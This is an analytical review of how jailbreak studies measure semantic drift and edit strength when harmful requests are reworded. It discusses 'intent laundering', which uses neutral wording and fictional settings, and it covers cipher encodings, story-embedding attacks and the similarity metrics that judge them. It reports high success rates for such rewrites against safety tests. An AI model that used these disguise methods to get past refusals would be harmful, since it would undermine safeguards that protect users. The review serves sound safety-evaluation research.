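A fictional setting preserves a request only if the facts or methods in the answer also work in reality. A hall with 17 rows of 24 seats has 408 seats even if the prompt puts it on a space station. But if a request for the fastest train from Paris to Lyon is rewritten to be about trains in an imaginary kingdom, the answer won't help someone make the real trip.

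*Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) examines whether common safety tests measure a model's response to harmful intent or only to alarming language. Its method, also called intent laundering, aims to keep the request the same while making two changes to the prompt. It replaces loaded words with neutral or positive ones, or with descriptions, and it moves real people, institutions and situations into an invented setting such as a game. Golchin and Wetter wrote a few examples by hand and then had GPT-5.1 rewrite the remaining requests.

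They tested ten models. Four date from 2024 and are now historical, and the newer ones include Gemini 3 Pro and GLM 5.1. After removing near-duplicates, they used 207 requests from AdvBench and 200 from HarmBench. On AdvBench, the mean attack success rate was 3.86% for the original requests and 87.54% after a single rewrite of each. The HarmBench rate rose from 10.55% to 79.10%. On StrongREJECT, which they hadn't used to develop the method, the originals succeeded 3.54% of the time and the rewrites 88.06%. After the rewrite, the rate was above 70% for every model on every set.

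Golchin and Wetter conclude that these test sets largely measure reactions to loaded words, which makes models look safer than they are. The requests in them often name crimes bluntly or contain phrases such as "step-by-step instructions", whereas real attackers have good reason to be less open. A model could pass by refusing requests with such wording and still comply when the same requests are reworded. They suspect that developers' private tests and safety training share this weakness, since their method worked on models from many companies. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the models' behaviour and did not examine the private tests.

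The main objection is that the rewrites may no longer make the same requests. A fictional setting can turn a request for real instructions into one for a believable story. Even deleting a loaded phrase can remove part of a request. For example, "408" fully answers "What is 17 times 24?" but not "What is 17 times 24, step by step?", which is also a request for the working.

Golchin and Wetter used the answers to check whether a rewritten prompt still made the same request. GPT-4o described the malicious intent of each original request, and a GPT-5.1 judge then rated each answer for safety and practicality. The safety rating covered only harm related to that intent, so an answer to a changed request should count as safer. The practicality rating measured whether the details would work in the real world with reasonable adjustments. An attack succeeded only if the answer was both unsafe and practical.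 The original requests were judged only on safety, so the practicality condition made the comparison harder for the rewrites.

This comes close to the same-answer standard, so wholesale drift is unlikely to explain such a large increase. The judge's reliability is less certain. On average, over 98% of the answers it rated unsafe also passed the second test, for practicality, so that test excluded very little. The judge, GPT-5.1, had also written the rewrites, although it judged the answers in separate calls.

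Three human experts reviewed 100 answers, and the judge's verdicts matched their majority verdict on 90% of answers for safety and 94% for practicality. But if nearly all the answers are practical, a judge that labels every answer practical will also match the human verdicts most of the time. The experts agreed with one another on practicality in only 77.33% of comparisons. A stronger check would compare each answer with an unrestricted model's reply to the original request, as Kramár and colleagues did.

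Even if every rewrite kept its request, Golchin and Wetter's results wouldn't show how much each change contributed, because they compared the original requests with versions that had both new words and a new setting. Loaded words may trigger refusals, as they argue, or models may be more willing to answer anything that looks like fiction. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to test new words in a real setting and loaded words in a fictional one.

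## Measuring semantic drift

A yes-or-no judgment of whether a rewrite makes the same request is enough to assess a single jailbreak. To compare thousands of rewrites, researchers need a measure they can apply consistently. They use five: the angle between embeddings, two-way entailment, human ratings, a language model's judgment, and a test of whether the target model can recover the request. All five compare a rewrite with its original. Differences among rewrites of the same request do not count as drift.

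### The angle between two embeddings

The cheapest measure subtracts embedding similarity from one:

drift(*x*, *y*) = 1 − (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

Here *x* is the original request, *y* is the rewrite, and *u* and *v* are their embeddings. The dot product *u* · *v* multiplies the matching numbers in *u* and *v* and adds the results. The length ‖*u*‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in *u*.

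Suppose a toy model embeds the original prompt as (3, 4) and the rewrite as (4, 3). The dot product is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24, and both embeddings have length 5. The cosine is 24/25 = 0.96, so the drift is 1 − 0.96 = 0.04. This means that the two embeddings point in nearly the same direction, not that 4% of the meaning has been lost.

*Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) suggests, as a rough guide for the Sentence-BERT family of encoders, that text with a drift above about 0.30 sounds noticeably different to a human reader. In the study, language models wrote code and explained it, while the researchers gradually hid the function's name and replaced ordinary words with jargon. Hiding the name alone raised the median drift of the explanations from 0 to about 0.24. Yet in more than half of the cases where an explanation drifted by 0.30 or more, the code still passed the original tests.

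Some jailbreak research treats cosine similarity as a direct measure of intent. *The Art of the Jailbreak* scores rewrites on their embedding similarity to the original, which stands for preserved malicious intent, and on a classifier's estimate of how unsafe they look. The best rewrites are supposed to be close to the original but look safe. A prompt about how to prevent the harm could meet both conditions if the embedding model separates opposites poorly, although it no longer makes the harmful request.

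### Opposites that look close and codes that look distant

Many embedding models separate opposites badly. Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022), in *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, tested the Universal Sentence Encoder, a 2018 model that TextFooler relied on. The encoder gave "This movie is so good" a similarity of 0.90 with "This movie is so bad" and 0.89 with "This movie is so tasty", so any threshold that accepted "tasty" would also accept "bad".

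Herel and colleagues trace the problem to training. Many encoders learn by predicting a word from the text around it, or the surrounding text from the word. "Good" and "bad" both often follow "this movie is so", so training gives them similar embeddings. "Times" and "plus" also both usually appear between two numbers, so "What is 17 plus 24?" will probably score as a close match for the original arithmetic question.

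Newer encoders have not fully solved this. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) found that most of the general-purpose encoders it tested did not score a paraphrase of a news headline much higher than the headline's negation. *Sentence Smith* (2025) tested which controlled changes to sentences fooled embedding models. Negation accounted for about 29% of the models' mistakes, and replacing a word with a more general one accounted for about 9%. One encoder, sentence-t5-large, did well on every kind of change. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) likewise found that only some models could tell the same concept from a different one. Anyone who uses cosine drift should therefore first test the chosen encoder on pairs such as "times" and "plus".

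Encoded text causes the opposite error. Language models and encoders process text as tokens, short pieces that are often whole words in ordinary prose. An encoding such as a letter shift breaks words into unfamiliar fragments, and *Broken-Token* (2025) uses the resulting change in characters per token to detect obfuscated prompts. An encoder trained on few such fragments is unlikely to place "Jung vf 17 gvzrf 24?" near a question about multiplication. The cosine would probably show large drift, even though anyone who knows the rule can restore every letter.

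Activity inside chat models provides some indirect evidence about semantic drift. *Recoverable but Unused* (Bin Safi, 2026) studied Arabic, Hindi and English requests rewritten in other characters, such as Arabic in Latin letters. For each version a model read, the study recorded the 100 most active internal features, which are patterns of activity that a separate program had learned to pick out. The original requests shared 59% to 77% of these features with paraphrases in the same script, but only 21% to 54% with re-scripted versions. Overlap fell similarly for harmless and harmful requests. Yet the models could often identify what the re-scripted text meant, so a large internal difference did not prove that the request's meaning was lost.

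### Setting a similarity threshold

Researchers choose a similarity threshold and accept only rewrites that score above it. TextFooler accepted substitute words with a similarity as low as 0.5, which helps explain why its altered texts fell short of the average rating of 4 out of 5 that Morris and colleagues required.

The researchers then looked for thresholds that matched human judgement. They showed people pairs of words, asked whether replacing one with the other would preserve a sentence's meaning, and used the answers to set a minimum word similarity of 0.9. They then generated texts at five sentence-similarity thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and had ten people rate each of 100 examples per threshold. At 0.98, people on average agreed that the meaning was preserved. These two thresholds and a grammar check were the stricter requirements that sharply reduced TextFooler's success.

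Even a sentence similarity threshold of 0.98 did little without the word threshold. On IMDB film reviews, the attack succeeded 13.9% of the time with the full set of checks, 45.0% with only the sentence threshold removed, and 87.1% with only the word threshold removed. One likely reason is that a few changed words barely move the embedding of a long review. On a set of much shorter reviews, removing the word threshold raised success only to 52.9%. The same problem could affect long jailbreak prompts. If a rewrite changes "17 rows of 24 seats" to "17 rows of 25 seats" in a 300-word story, the cosine similarity for the whole text will hardly change, but the answer will be wrong.

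Herel and colleagues measured how loose thresholds affect attack results. They ran TextFooler and the stricter version by Morris and colleagues on four sets of reviews and tweets, and five annotators scored pairs of texts from 1 to 4 for how similar their meanings were. A pair passed if its average score was at least 2.5. The researchers concluded that up to 70% of the examples such attacks produce should be discarded because they don't preserve the meaning.

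They propose reporting a "real" success rate, which counts only attacks that both fool the classifier and keep the meaning:

real success rate = success rate × share of successes that keep the meaning

For example, if 80 of 100 attacks succeed but only 30% of those keep the meaning, the real success rate is 24%. In one of their tests, TextFooler's success rate on short film reviews was 96.4%, but its real rate was 41.5%. On Yelp reviews, the rate fell from 90.5% to 7.2%, so annotators rejected about 92% of the apparent successes, more than the headline figure suggests. The annotators may also have been generous, because their instructions asked whether the texts had a "similar meaning", which is close to the wording that Morris and colleagues warn against.

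Herel and colleagues built another encoder by averaging embeddings from seven classifiers trained on labelled data. It lowered the similarity of the "good" and "bad" sentences to 0.63 and raised that of "good" and "tasty" to 0.95. The real success rate on the short film reviews rose to 61.4% when TextFooler used this encoder as its filter. Several of the classifiers had learned to recognise sentiment or emotion, which suits film reviews but may not help distinguish "times" from "plus".

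Both studies attacked text classifiers that are now of historical interest, but their results on measuring similarity still apply. A similarity threshold is only meaningful for a particular encoder and kind of text. Morris and colleagues settled on 0.98 and Herel and colleagues on 0.95, each with their own encoder. A paper that reports "similarity above 0.8" without a human check has not shown that its rewrites preserved the original requests.

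*Dialogue Injection Attack* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined rewrites by ReNeLLM, an automated jailbreak method that rewords a request and places it inside an ordinary task. The rewrites' average similarity to the originals was only 0.458 on AdvBench and 0.506 on HEx-PHI, two sets of harmful requests. When the researchers counted only rewrites above a similarity threshold, the success rate against GPT-4o, a 2024 model, fell as the threshold rose. They conclude that ReNeLLM succeeds more often because its rewrites lose some of the original meaning.

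Another possible explanation is that a model refuses the rewrites with high similarity because they still resemble requests from its safety training, since these rewrites probably changed the fewest words. Meng and colleagues judged success with guards that classify replies as safe or unsafe, which doesn't establish whether a reply answered the original request. Their result shows that low similarity was associated with success for this attack.

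### Entailment in both directions

One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second. "The hall has 408 seats" entails "The hall has more than 400 seats", but not the reverse. Two texts have the same meaning, in this sense, if each entails the other. Researchers use a natural language inference model, a classifier trained to say whether one text entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another, and require a verdict of entailment in both directions. A simple way to turn this into a drift score would be:

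drift(*x*, *y*) = 1 − min(*P*(*x* entails *y*), *P*(*y* entails *x*))

If the model gives an entailment score of 0.95 in one direction and 0.40 in the other, the drift is 0.60, or one minus the lower score. Using the lower score prevents a high score in one direction from masking a detail that the rewrite left out. Entailment also handles negation directly, since a sentence and its negation contradict each other however similar their words are.

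A question is neither true nor false, so to test entailment between requests, an evaluator can first turn each one into a statement, such as "The user wants to know the product of 17 and 24." Requiring entailment in both directions is still stricter than necessary to support a jailbreak claim. A rewrite that asks for the first 30 multiples of 17 would fail the test, although a full answer to it contains the product, 408.

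*D-Judge* (Gong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) checked two-way entailment and cosine similarity against human labels on the same texts. The paper's defence rewords a model's answers to mislead the program an attacker uses to measure progress, but it must preserve the answers' meaning. Annotators judged whether each of 100 reworded answers gave the same amount of actionable information as the original. The cosine filter accepted pairs with a similarity above 0.8.

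| Filter | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way entailment | 73.0% | 90.0% | 72.0% |
| Cosine above 0.8 | 71.0% | 88.3% | 70.7% |

Precision is the share of the filter's accepted rewrites that annotators also accepted, and recall is the share of the annotators' accepted rewrites that the filter also accepted. Gong and colleagues prefer entailment, but it classified only two more of the 100 rewrites correctly than the cosine filter did. The figures also imply that the annotators accepted 75 of the 100, so a filter that accepted everything would have had an accuracy of 75%, higher than either filter's. The filters were still useful for building a clean set of rewrites. Each accepted 60, of which 54 were faithful with entailment and 53 with cosine, but each also discarded more than 20 good rewrites.

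These were rewrites of answers, and the rewriter was told to keep every fact. Jailbreak rewrites often add stories, change languages or hide words, so both filters may do worse on them.

### Human ratings and model judges

People can notice a changed number or a reversed purpose that an embedding misses, but they often disagree, even when the question is worded as carefully as the one Morris and colleagues used. For the original attacks, an average of only about five of the ten raters chose the most popular of the five options. A mean rating can therefore hide disagreement, and the results of a study with one or two raters may reflect those raters' personal standards.

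Human checks are also expensive, so researchers often keep them small. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) used cosine similarity to measure whether ordinary texts kept their content after a language model rewrote them. Four of the researchers rated 20 pairs, averaging 2.97 out of 3. This supports using embeddings for routine polishing, where the rewrite isn't meant to disguise anything. It is weak evidence about attacks, which researchers often select because they get past a filter.

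Karne gives a better example for harmful requests. A language model wrote each of 647 requests at three levels of explicitness, and language models then checked in two further passes that all versions asked for the same thing. They had to confirm that the actor, the goal and any details such as targets, quantities or methods had stayed the same. They also applied a form of two-way entailment adapted to requests, deciding whether a compliant answer to the new version would satisfy the original request, and vice versa.

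The rewriter tried again if either judge found a change of intent or if the versions were too close in explicitness. This happened with 242 of the 647 requests. Two people then examined 100 of the finished sets. One judged that all three versions made the same request in 97% of the sets, and the other judged that they did in 100%.

That is good evidence that the final rewrites were faithful, but it doesn't show how well the model judges detect bad ones. The people saw only sets that had already passed, and they answered a looser question about whether the versions had the same target and asked for the same kind of help. One of the two judges, Claude Opus 5, was also the main rewriter, so it may have missed its own mistakes. A stricter test would mix in rewrites with deliberate errors, such as "17 times 25", and report how many the judges and people caught.

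### Asking the target model what it was asked

A rewrite can score as faithful on all the measures so far even if the target model can't understand it. A recovery test prompts the target model to state what the rewrite requests and compares its reply with the original request. This measures recoverability, which depends on the model as well as the text. For example, a letter shift preserves the whole request, but a weak model may fail to undo it. If a model fails the test, trying the rewrite on a stronger model or a person with the key can show whether the request was missing or just hard to read.

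A refusal doesn't always show that a model understood a disguised request, because some models refuse anything in an unfamiliar format. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) sent harmful and harmless prompts in special mathematical letters to a Mistral model from 2024. The model refused every prompt and could decode none of the text. Zhang and colleagues therefore measure decoding ability first, and treat a model's refusals as uninformative if it can't read the encoding.

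Bin Safi designed two recovery tests in which refusal can't affect the score. In one, the model sees a rewritten request and four possible meanings, and the researcher reads the probabilities that it assigns to the letters A to D. The model never writes a reply, so it has no chance to refuse. For the arithmetic question, the prompt might show "Jung vf 17 gvzrf 24?" with these options:

- What is 17 times 24?
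- What is 17 plus 24?
- What is 17 minus 24?
- Who is 17 times 24?

The wrong options have to resemble the right one, because a model could rule out an option on an unrelated subject, such as trains, from the numbers without decoding a word. Bin Safi therefore chose wrong options with similar vocabulary and length. Small models also tend to favour certain letters (one chose B in only 2 of 180 trials), so Bin Safi put the correct answer in each of the four positions in turn. A control question, in which the correct option was an exact copy of the text, tested whether a model could handle the format. Six of the 18 combinations of model and script failed, so Bin Safi reported no result for them.

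A model that can't read anything will still be right about 25% of the time. If it recognises a share *s* of requests and guesses evenly on the rest, its accuracy *a* is *s* + (1 − *s*)/4, which gives:

*s* = (*a* − 0.25) / 0.75

An accuracy of 62.5% would therefore mean that the model really recognised half of the requests.

In the other test, the model writes the request in normal script, and its output is compared with the known text character by character. The model has no options to choose from, but it could convert the letters correctly without understanding the sentence. The weakness of multiple choice is that seeing the answer among the options makes it easier to recognise. Neither test proves that the model works out the meaning when it is simply answering the prompt, and Bin Safi found that models often don't, as the section on encodings describes.

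Researchers who can't see a model's probabilities have to test its comprehension by asking it to restate the prompt. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), Gemini tried to restate the two main parts of prompts that mixed languages, and a judge marked both parts correct for 1,895 of 2,693 prompts, or 70.4%. The paper excludes the other prompts from its refusal analysis only as a side check, because the rewriting itself affects which prompts the model understands. The remaining prompts may be shorter, plainer or easier to refuse than the original set as a whole.

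A recovery test can also start from the answer. In *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026) give a language model only the target model's reply and ask it to infer the request that the reply fulfils, ignoring anything the reply merely repeats or declines to provide. The model then writes five decoys that resemble the original request but ask for something different. In five separate comparisons, it judges whether the reconstruction, a decoy or neither matches the original. The reply counts as a success if the model chooses the reconstruction in most comparisons. Unlike comparing prompts, this test detects drift that occurs when the target model misreads a faithful rewrite.

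On both StrongREJECT and HarmBench, the method had a lower average error against human labels than the other judging methods tested. It rarely mistakes a refusal for an answer, but it misses many real answers. On SORRY-Bench, another labelled collection, the request could not be recovered from about 40% of the substantive answers that had fulfilled it. One answer can fit several requests, as in the arithmetic example, where the bare reply "408" answers both "What is 17 times 24?" and "What is 12 times 34?"

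Davis and colleagues calculate what this means for a success rate. Let *r* be the share of replies from which the request can be recovered, α the largest share of real answers that hide the request, and β the largest share of other replies that reveal it. The true success rate φ then lies within these limits:

(*r* − β) / (1 − β) ≤ φ ≤ *r* / (1 − α)

If *r* is 30%, α is 40% and β is 1%, the true rate is between about 29% and 50%. An attack may therefore succeed considerably more often than a low recovery rate indicates, particularly if the answers are short.

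### Matching the measure to the rewrite

None of these studies compares cosine drift with human judgement across the main types of jailbreak rewrite, so evaluators have to choose a measure based on how each one fails. They can usually first undo any rule-based edits and then compare the remaining text with the original prompt.

| Type of rewrite | Most suitable measure | Main thing to check |
|---|---|---|
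| Synonyms and changes of sentence form | Two-way entailment, with cosine drift as a first filter | Numbers, negation and opposites |
| Translation | Entailment after translating back, plus bilingual raters | Errors that the back-translation introduced or repaired |
| Stories, roles and stated purposes | A model judge that asks whether the answers would match, checked by people | Details that hold only inside the story |
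| Encodings | Exact comparison after decoding, then a recovery test | Whether this target model can read the code |
| Terms defined in the prompt | Comparison after putting the original terms back, then a recovery test | Whether the model applies the definition |
| "How" changed to "why" | Comparison of the answer with the original request | Whether the answer contains usable content |

Combined rewrites need more than one of these checks. If an attacker translates the question about 17 rows of 24 seats into French and then shifts the letters, an evaluator can decode it exactly, translate it back and ask a judge whether the number of seats would answer the original question. A recovery test on the encoded version then shows whether the target model can recover the question by itself. If the first check fails, the attacker wrote a different request. If only the second fails, the rewrite preserved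 the request but the target model can't recover it.

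## Measuring edit strength

Edit strength depends only on how much of the text changes. Replacing "times" with "plus" in the arithmetic question is a light edit because it affects one word in five, even though it changes the request. Rewriting the original question as the one about rows of seats keeps the request the same but counts as a heavy edit.

A model trained to refuse arithmetic might still refuse the seat question, even though the edit is large and faithful. To test whether heavier rewrites work better, researchers therefore have to measure the size of an edit separately from its results. If they defined a "strong" rewrite as one that worked, strong rewrites would work better by definition.

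### Counting characters and words

The usual measure of edit strength is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. The result depends on whether an evaluator counts characters or words. In a text of twenty characters and five words, changing 24 to 25 alters 5% of the characters but 20% of the words.

Long texts leave room for more edits, so researchers usually divide the number of edits by a text's length. *Simpler becomes Harder* (2024), a study of simplified texts, divides by the length of the original, so the result can exceed 1 when the new version adds an explanation. *Revisiting non-English Text Simplification* (2023) divides by the length of the longer text, which keeps the result between 0 and 1. The table applies both methods to rewrites of "What is 17 times 24?", counting words and ignoring punctuation.

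| Rewrite | Word edits | Divided by original length | Divided by longer text | Still asks for 408? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What is 17 plus 24?" | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | No |
| "What is 17 multiplied by 24?" | 2 | 0.40 | 0.33 | Yes |
| "Combien font 17 fois 24 ?" | 3 | 0.60 | 0.60 | Yes |
| "Jung vf 17 gvzrf 24?" | 3 | 0.60 | 0.60 | Yes, once decoded |
| "I'm checking my daughter's homework. What is 17 times 24?" | 5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | Yes |
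| "A hall has 17 rows of 24 seats. How many seats does it have?" | 12 | 2.40 | 0.86 | Yes |

The French and letter-shifted versions get the same score, although a model needs very different skills to read them. The homework version scores higher than the "multiplied by" version, even though it leaves the question unchanged. When an attack places a request inside a story, it helps to report the edits to the request separately from the text around it.

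Edit distance also exaggerates some changes. If the user puts the question before the remark about homework, all ten words survive, but the distance between the two versions is ten, the same as if every word had been replaced. *Assessing Human Editing Effort on LLM-Generated Texts via Compression-Based Edit Distance* (Devatine and Abraham, 2024) proposes a measure based on file compression that handles moved blocks better. A compressor that has already stored the first version can record a moved sentence as a short reference to it. The measure correlated closely with the time people spent editing, so it is a good guide to human effort, but edits that take more effort don't necessarily make a harmful request harder for a guard to detect.

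Even an accurate edit count is a poor measure of how much the meaning changed. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) had language models change how certain a sentence sounded, for example by replacing "is" with "may". This generally took two to six word edits, and the median cosine similarity stayed close to 1, so both edit distance and cosine drift could miss the change. The number of edits is also a poor guide to how a model will respond. In *Simpler becomes Harder*, the correlation between edit distance and the number of classifiers whose predictions changed was only about 0.34 in English, German and Italian. Those classifiers date from 2024 or earlier and weren't deciding whether to refuse, but the result suggests that edit distance shouldn't be used to measure an attack's power.

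### Many light edits or a few heavy ones

Two rewrites can have the same total amount of change but distribute it differently. Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *MixDetect*, a study of how AI edits human writing, split the total into two parts:

*S* = *Q* × *M*

Here *Q* is the scope, the share of words that the edit changes, and *M* is the intensity, the average size of the change to those words. An edit that changes 80% of the words with an intensity of 0.2 has the same total, 0.16, as one that changes 20% of the words with an intensity of 0.8. The first might swap synonyms throughout a prompt, and the second might replace only the key terms.

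Bao and colleagues calculate the intensity of a substituted word as one minus its embedding similarity to the word it replaced. Intensity is therefore closer to semantic drift than to edit strength, and researchers who want to keep the two apart should report scope, either alone or with a plain edit distance. Their labels also ignore deletions, because a deleted word has no position in the edited text. Cutting "What is 17 times 24?" to "What is 17?" would score zero, even though it removes the calculation. Ignoring deletions is reasonable for a tool that looks for AI-written words, but anyone measuring rewrites would need to count them.

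### Letters, tokens and levels

Attackers who use ciphers can control edit strength by choosing how many letters of the alphabet to replace, from 0 (plain text) to 26 (every letter). The same setting changes some prompts more than others. For example, "What is 17 times 24?" uses only eight different letters, so a cipher that replaces 13 of the 26 could change all of them or none.

Papers may also number this scale in the opposite direction. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) reports results by the number of letters left unchanged, so 26 means no encoding. The highest success rate against Mistral-7B, a historical model, was 81%, at the unencoded end of the scale. With every letter replaced, no version of the attack exceeded 17%. A reader who mistook the number of unchanged letters for edit strength would conclude that heavier encoding worked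 better, although the results suggest the opposite.

Another measure of edit strength is the number of tokens an attack adds. Zhu and colleagues used this count as a proxy for complexity when they studied capability loss. It is easy to compute for any attack, but it is zero for a rewrite that changes every word and keeps the length the same.

Many researchers ask a language model for a "minor" or "major" rewrite. This gives an ordered scale, but how much each level changes the text depends on the model. In *Almost AI, Almost Human*, Saha and Feizi (2025) asked several models to polish 300 human-written texts to four degrees while keeping the meaning. The table shows the average edit distance and cosine similarity for two of the models, both from 2024 and no longer current.

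| Requested change | GPT-4o: distance | GPT-4o: cosine | Llama 3.1 70B: distance | Llama 3.1 70B: cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely minor | 0.15 | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| Minor | 0.35 | 0.97 | 0.21 | 0.97 |
| Slightly major | 0.59 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.94 |
| Major | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.91 |

GPT-4o made larger changes than Llama when asked for light edits and smaller changes when asked for major edits. The two models still differed when told to edit exactly 10% of the words, with an average distance of 0.16 for GPT-4o and 0.07 for Llama. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) reports that newer models, including Qwen-3 and Kimi K2, also failed to keep to the requested percentage.

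The average cosine similarities probably understate how far the heaviest edits drifted in meaning, because Saha and Feizi removed every text with a similarity below 0.85. Only 212 of Llama's 300 major rewrites remain in their dataset, compared with 297 of its extremely minor ones.

It is best to treat a level as an instruction to the rewriter and to report the measured edit distance beside it. Levels can also rank something other than the amount of editing. Karne tested three versions of each request that differ in explicitness, or how openly they state their aim, and a less explicit version may need only a few new words.

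### Complexity in real conversations

Researchers studying real-world jailbreaks rarely have the original request, so they can't calculate an edit distance, but they can test whether jailbreak prompts are more elaborate than ordinary ones. In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) collected about 2.2 million conversations from six public sources, including general chat logs and two events at which hackers tested chatbots. They calculated 12 measures of complexity for a sample of 103,981 conversations, including length, variety of vocabulary, readability and how well the text compresses.

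Most of the measures were not strongly correlated. Measures of length agreed closely, and similar measures correlated moderately, but a prompt that was complex in one respect was often ordinary in another. Creo and colleagues conclude that no single number captures complexity. The same caution applies to edit strength, because a prompt can change a lot in length but little in vocabulary, or the reverse.

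Jailbreaks were also hardly more complex than ordinary conversation. Creo and colleagues compared groups with Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a random item from one group scores higher than a random item from the other, minus the chance that it scores lower. A value of 0 means no overall difference, and they treated anything between −0.15 and 0.15 as negligible. The average over 36 comparisons was 0.016. Positive and negative values can cancel out in an average, but only three comparisons fell outside the negligible range, and all three were between successful jailbreaks and normal conversations.

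The largest of the three differences was in length, at 0.20. If ties are ignored, this means a random message from a successful jailbreak was longer than a random normal one about 60% of the time. The other two were in vocabulary variety and compression, which both tended to fall as texts got longer, so all three differences may largely reflect length.

*Do Anything Now* (2023), an earlier study, found a clearer difference, with jailbreak prompts averaging 555 tokens, 1.5 times as many as regular prompts. It examined prompts that people had collected and shared as jailbreaks, many of them long role-play scenarios. Creo and colleagues counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if a classifier gave both the user's and the assistant's text a toxicity score above 0.5, whatever the user was trying to do.

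That definition is a serious weakness for the study of rewriting. A user who swears at a chatbot and gets a rude reply counts as a jailbreaker. Someone who gets a dangerous answer by disguising the request in polite language counts as a normal user because the prompt isn't toxic, so the best rewrites would be in the comparison group. Toxicity labels also vary between classifiers. *WildChat* (2024), which describes one of the six sources, reports that one classifier flagged 8.12% of user messages and another flagged 6.05%, but only 3.73% were flagged by both.

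Creo and colleagues suggest that limits on human ingenuity keep jailbreaks simple, but acknowledge that researchers might develop more sophisticated ones that others could copy. Their evidence suggests that users who write toxic prompts seldom make them unusually complex. However, it can't show how heavily people rewrite refused requests, and the conversations are too old to reflect what users can do with today's automated tools.

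### Adjusting the level during a search

In *Dive into Ambiguity*, Wang and Huang (2026) let an attack adjust its edit strength as it runs. The attack rewords harmless common-sense questions until a model gives a false answer. In the arithmetic example, it would succeed if the model replied 398 instead of the correct 408. Like TextFooler, it works by causing a mistake rather than getting past a refusal, so its success rates don't carry over to jailbreaks.

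Drift can also inflate the number of errors counted. If a rewrite accidentally changes the question to 17 plus 24, a model that correctly replies 41 will be marked wrong, because the scoring program compares its reply with the original question's answer. To limit this, Wang and Huang had a language model check whether each rewrite kept the original intent and repair those that didn't.

The program rewrites at three levels. At the lightest level, one model makes small changes, such as substituting synonyms or reordering words. At the middle level, two models write versions and a third combines them. At the heaviest level, several models exchange and merge their versions. The heaviest level produced larger edit distances and less readable text, but the repairs kept similarity to the original from falling steeply. Wang and Huang define the levels by how strongly they alter meaning, but the levels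 changed the wording much more than the measured similarity.

The study tested 128 questions with up to 20 attempts each. The results are a poor guide to current systems because GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, LLaMA2-13B dates from 2023, and the study excluded reasoning models. The table shows the share of questions for which each search obtained a false answer.

| Search method | GPT-4.1 | LLaMA2-13B |
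|---|---|---|
| Random | 18.0% | 46.1% |
| Guided by edit distance | 22.7% | 46.9% |
| Guided by the model's output | 27.3% | 44.5% |
| Level adjusted, linear schedule | 39.8% | 60.9% |
| Level adjusted, quadratic schedule | 39.8% | 57.0% |
| Level adjusted, softmax schedule | 36.7% | 75.8% |
| Heaviest level throughout | 41.4% | 59.4% |

Guiding the search by the model's output helped against GPT-4.1, but the rewrites were less similar to the original questions and needed more repairs. This is unsurprising, because a search based only on the answers does nothing to keep the rewrites close to the question.

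Adjusting the level raised success much more, from 18.0% to 39.8% on GPT-4.1 and from 46.1% to as much as 75.8% on LLaMA2-13B. On GPT-4.1, however, using the heaviest level throughout did slightly better, by the equivalent of two questions out of 128, so the improvement over random search there can't be due to the adjustment itself. Adjustment did reduce the average number of calls to language models, from 538 with the fixed level to 466 with the quadratic schedule.

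The evidence for adjustment is stronger on LLaMA2-13B, where the softmax schedule's success rate was about 16 percentage points higher than the fixed level's. The other two schedules did about as well as the fixed level. Wang and Huang write that the fixed level had the highest success rate on every model, but their figures for LLaMA2-13B contradict this.

It is also unclear whether larger edits caused the improvement. Moving up a level changes more of the text, but it uses more models and gives more drafts to choose from. To separate these effects, researchers could have one model make heavy edits and several models make light ones.

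### Semantic dispersion and "semantic collapse"

The schedules choose a level according to how varied the current rewrites are. Wang and Huang measure this with semantic dispersion, the average distance of the rewrites' embeddings from their centre:

γ_t = (1/*N*) Σ ‖*v*_i − *c*‖

Here γ_t is the dispersion at step *t*, *N* is the number of rewrites, *v*_i is the embedding of rewrite *i*, and *c* is the average of all the embeddings. Suppose a toy model embeds four rewrites at (3, 1), (3, 5), (1, 3) and (5, 3). Their average is (3, 3) and each is a distance of 2 from it, so the dispersion is 2.

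Dispersion doesn't measure drift, because its formula doesn't include the original request. If every rewrite asked for 17 plus 24 in nearly the same words, the dispersion would be close to zero even though none of them preserved the original request. It doesn't measure edit strength either, because four heavy rewrites can resemble one another. Maple and colleagues use "dispersion" for something unrelated, the number of letters that a cipher changes.

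Wang and Huang argue that repeated rewriting leads to "semantic collapse", in which the variants become more and more alike. They support this with a bound on the dispersion at the next step:

γ_(t+1) ≤ *L*γ_t + *K*δ

*L* is at least 0 and less than 1, δ is the largest edit allowed at each step, and *K* is the most that one unit of editing can move an embedding. With *L* = 0.8, *K*δ = 0.1 and a starting dispersion of 1, the upper bound on dispersion falls to 0.9, 0.82 and about 0.76 over the first three steps, and approaches *K*δ/(1 − *L*) = 0.5.

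The weak point in Wang and Huang's proof is the assumption that each rewrite moves closer to the centre by at least the factor *L*, apart from small disturbances. This already assumes that rewrites converge, so the proof works out the consequences of collapse without showing that it happens.

The other two assumptions give a simpler bound without *L*. If every new rewrite is within δ of the same best prompt, its embedding is within *K*δ of that prompt's embedding. The centre is also within *K*δ of that prompt's embedding, so no rewrite can be more than 2*K*δ from the centre. In the numerical example, the dispersion would be at most 0.2 after a single step, below the theorem's eventual bound of 0.5. This implies only that small edits to one prompt produce similar prompts, not that they become more alike over time.

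The theorem also sets only an upper limit. Wang and Huang derive a lower limit from it too, but that doesn't follow, because zero dispersion at every step would satisfy the inequality.

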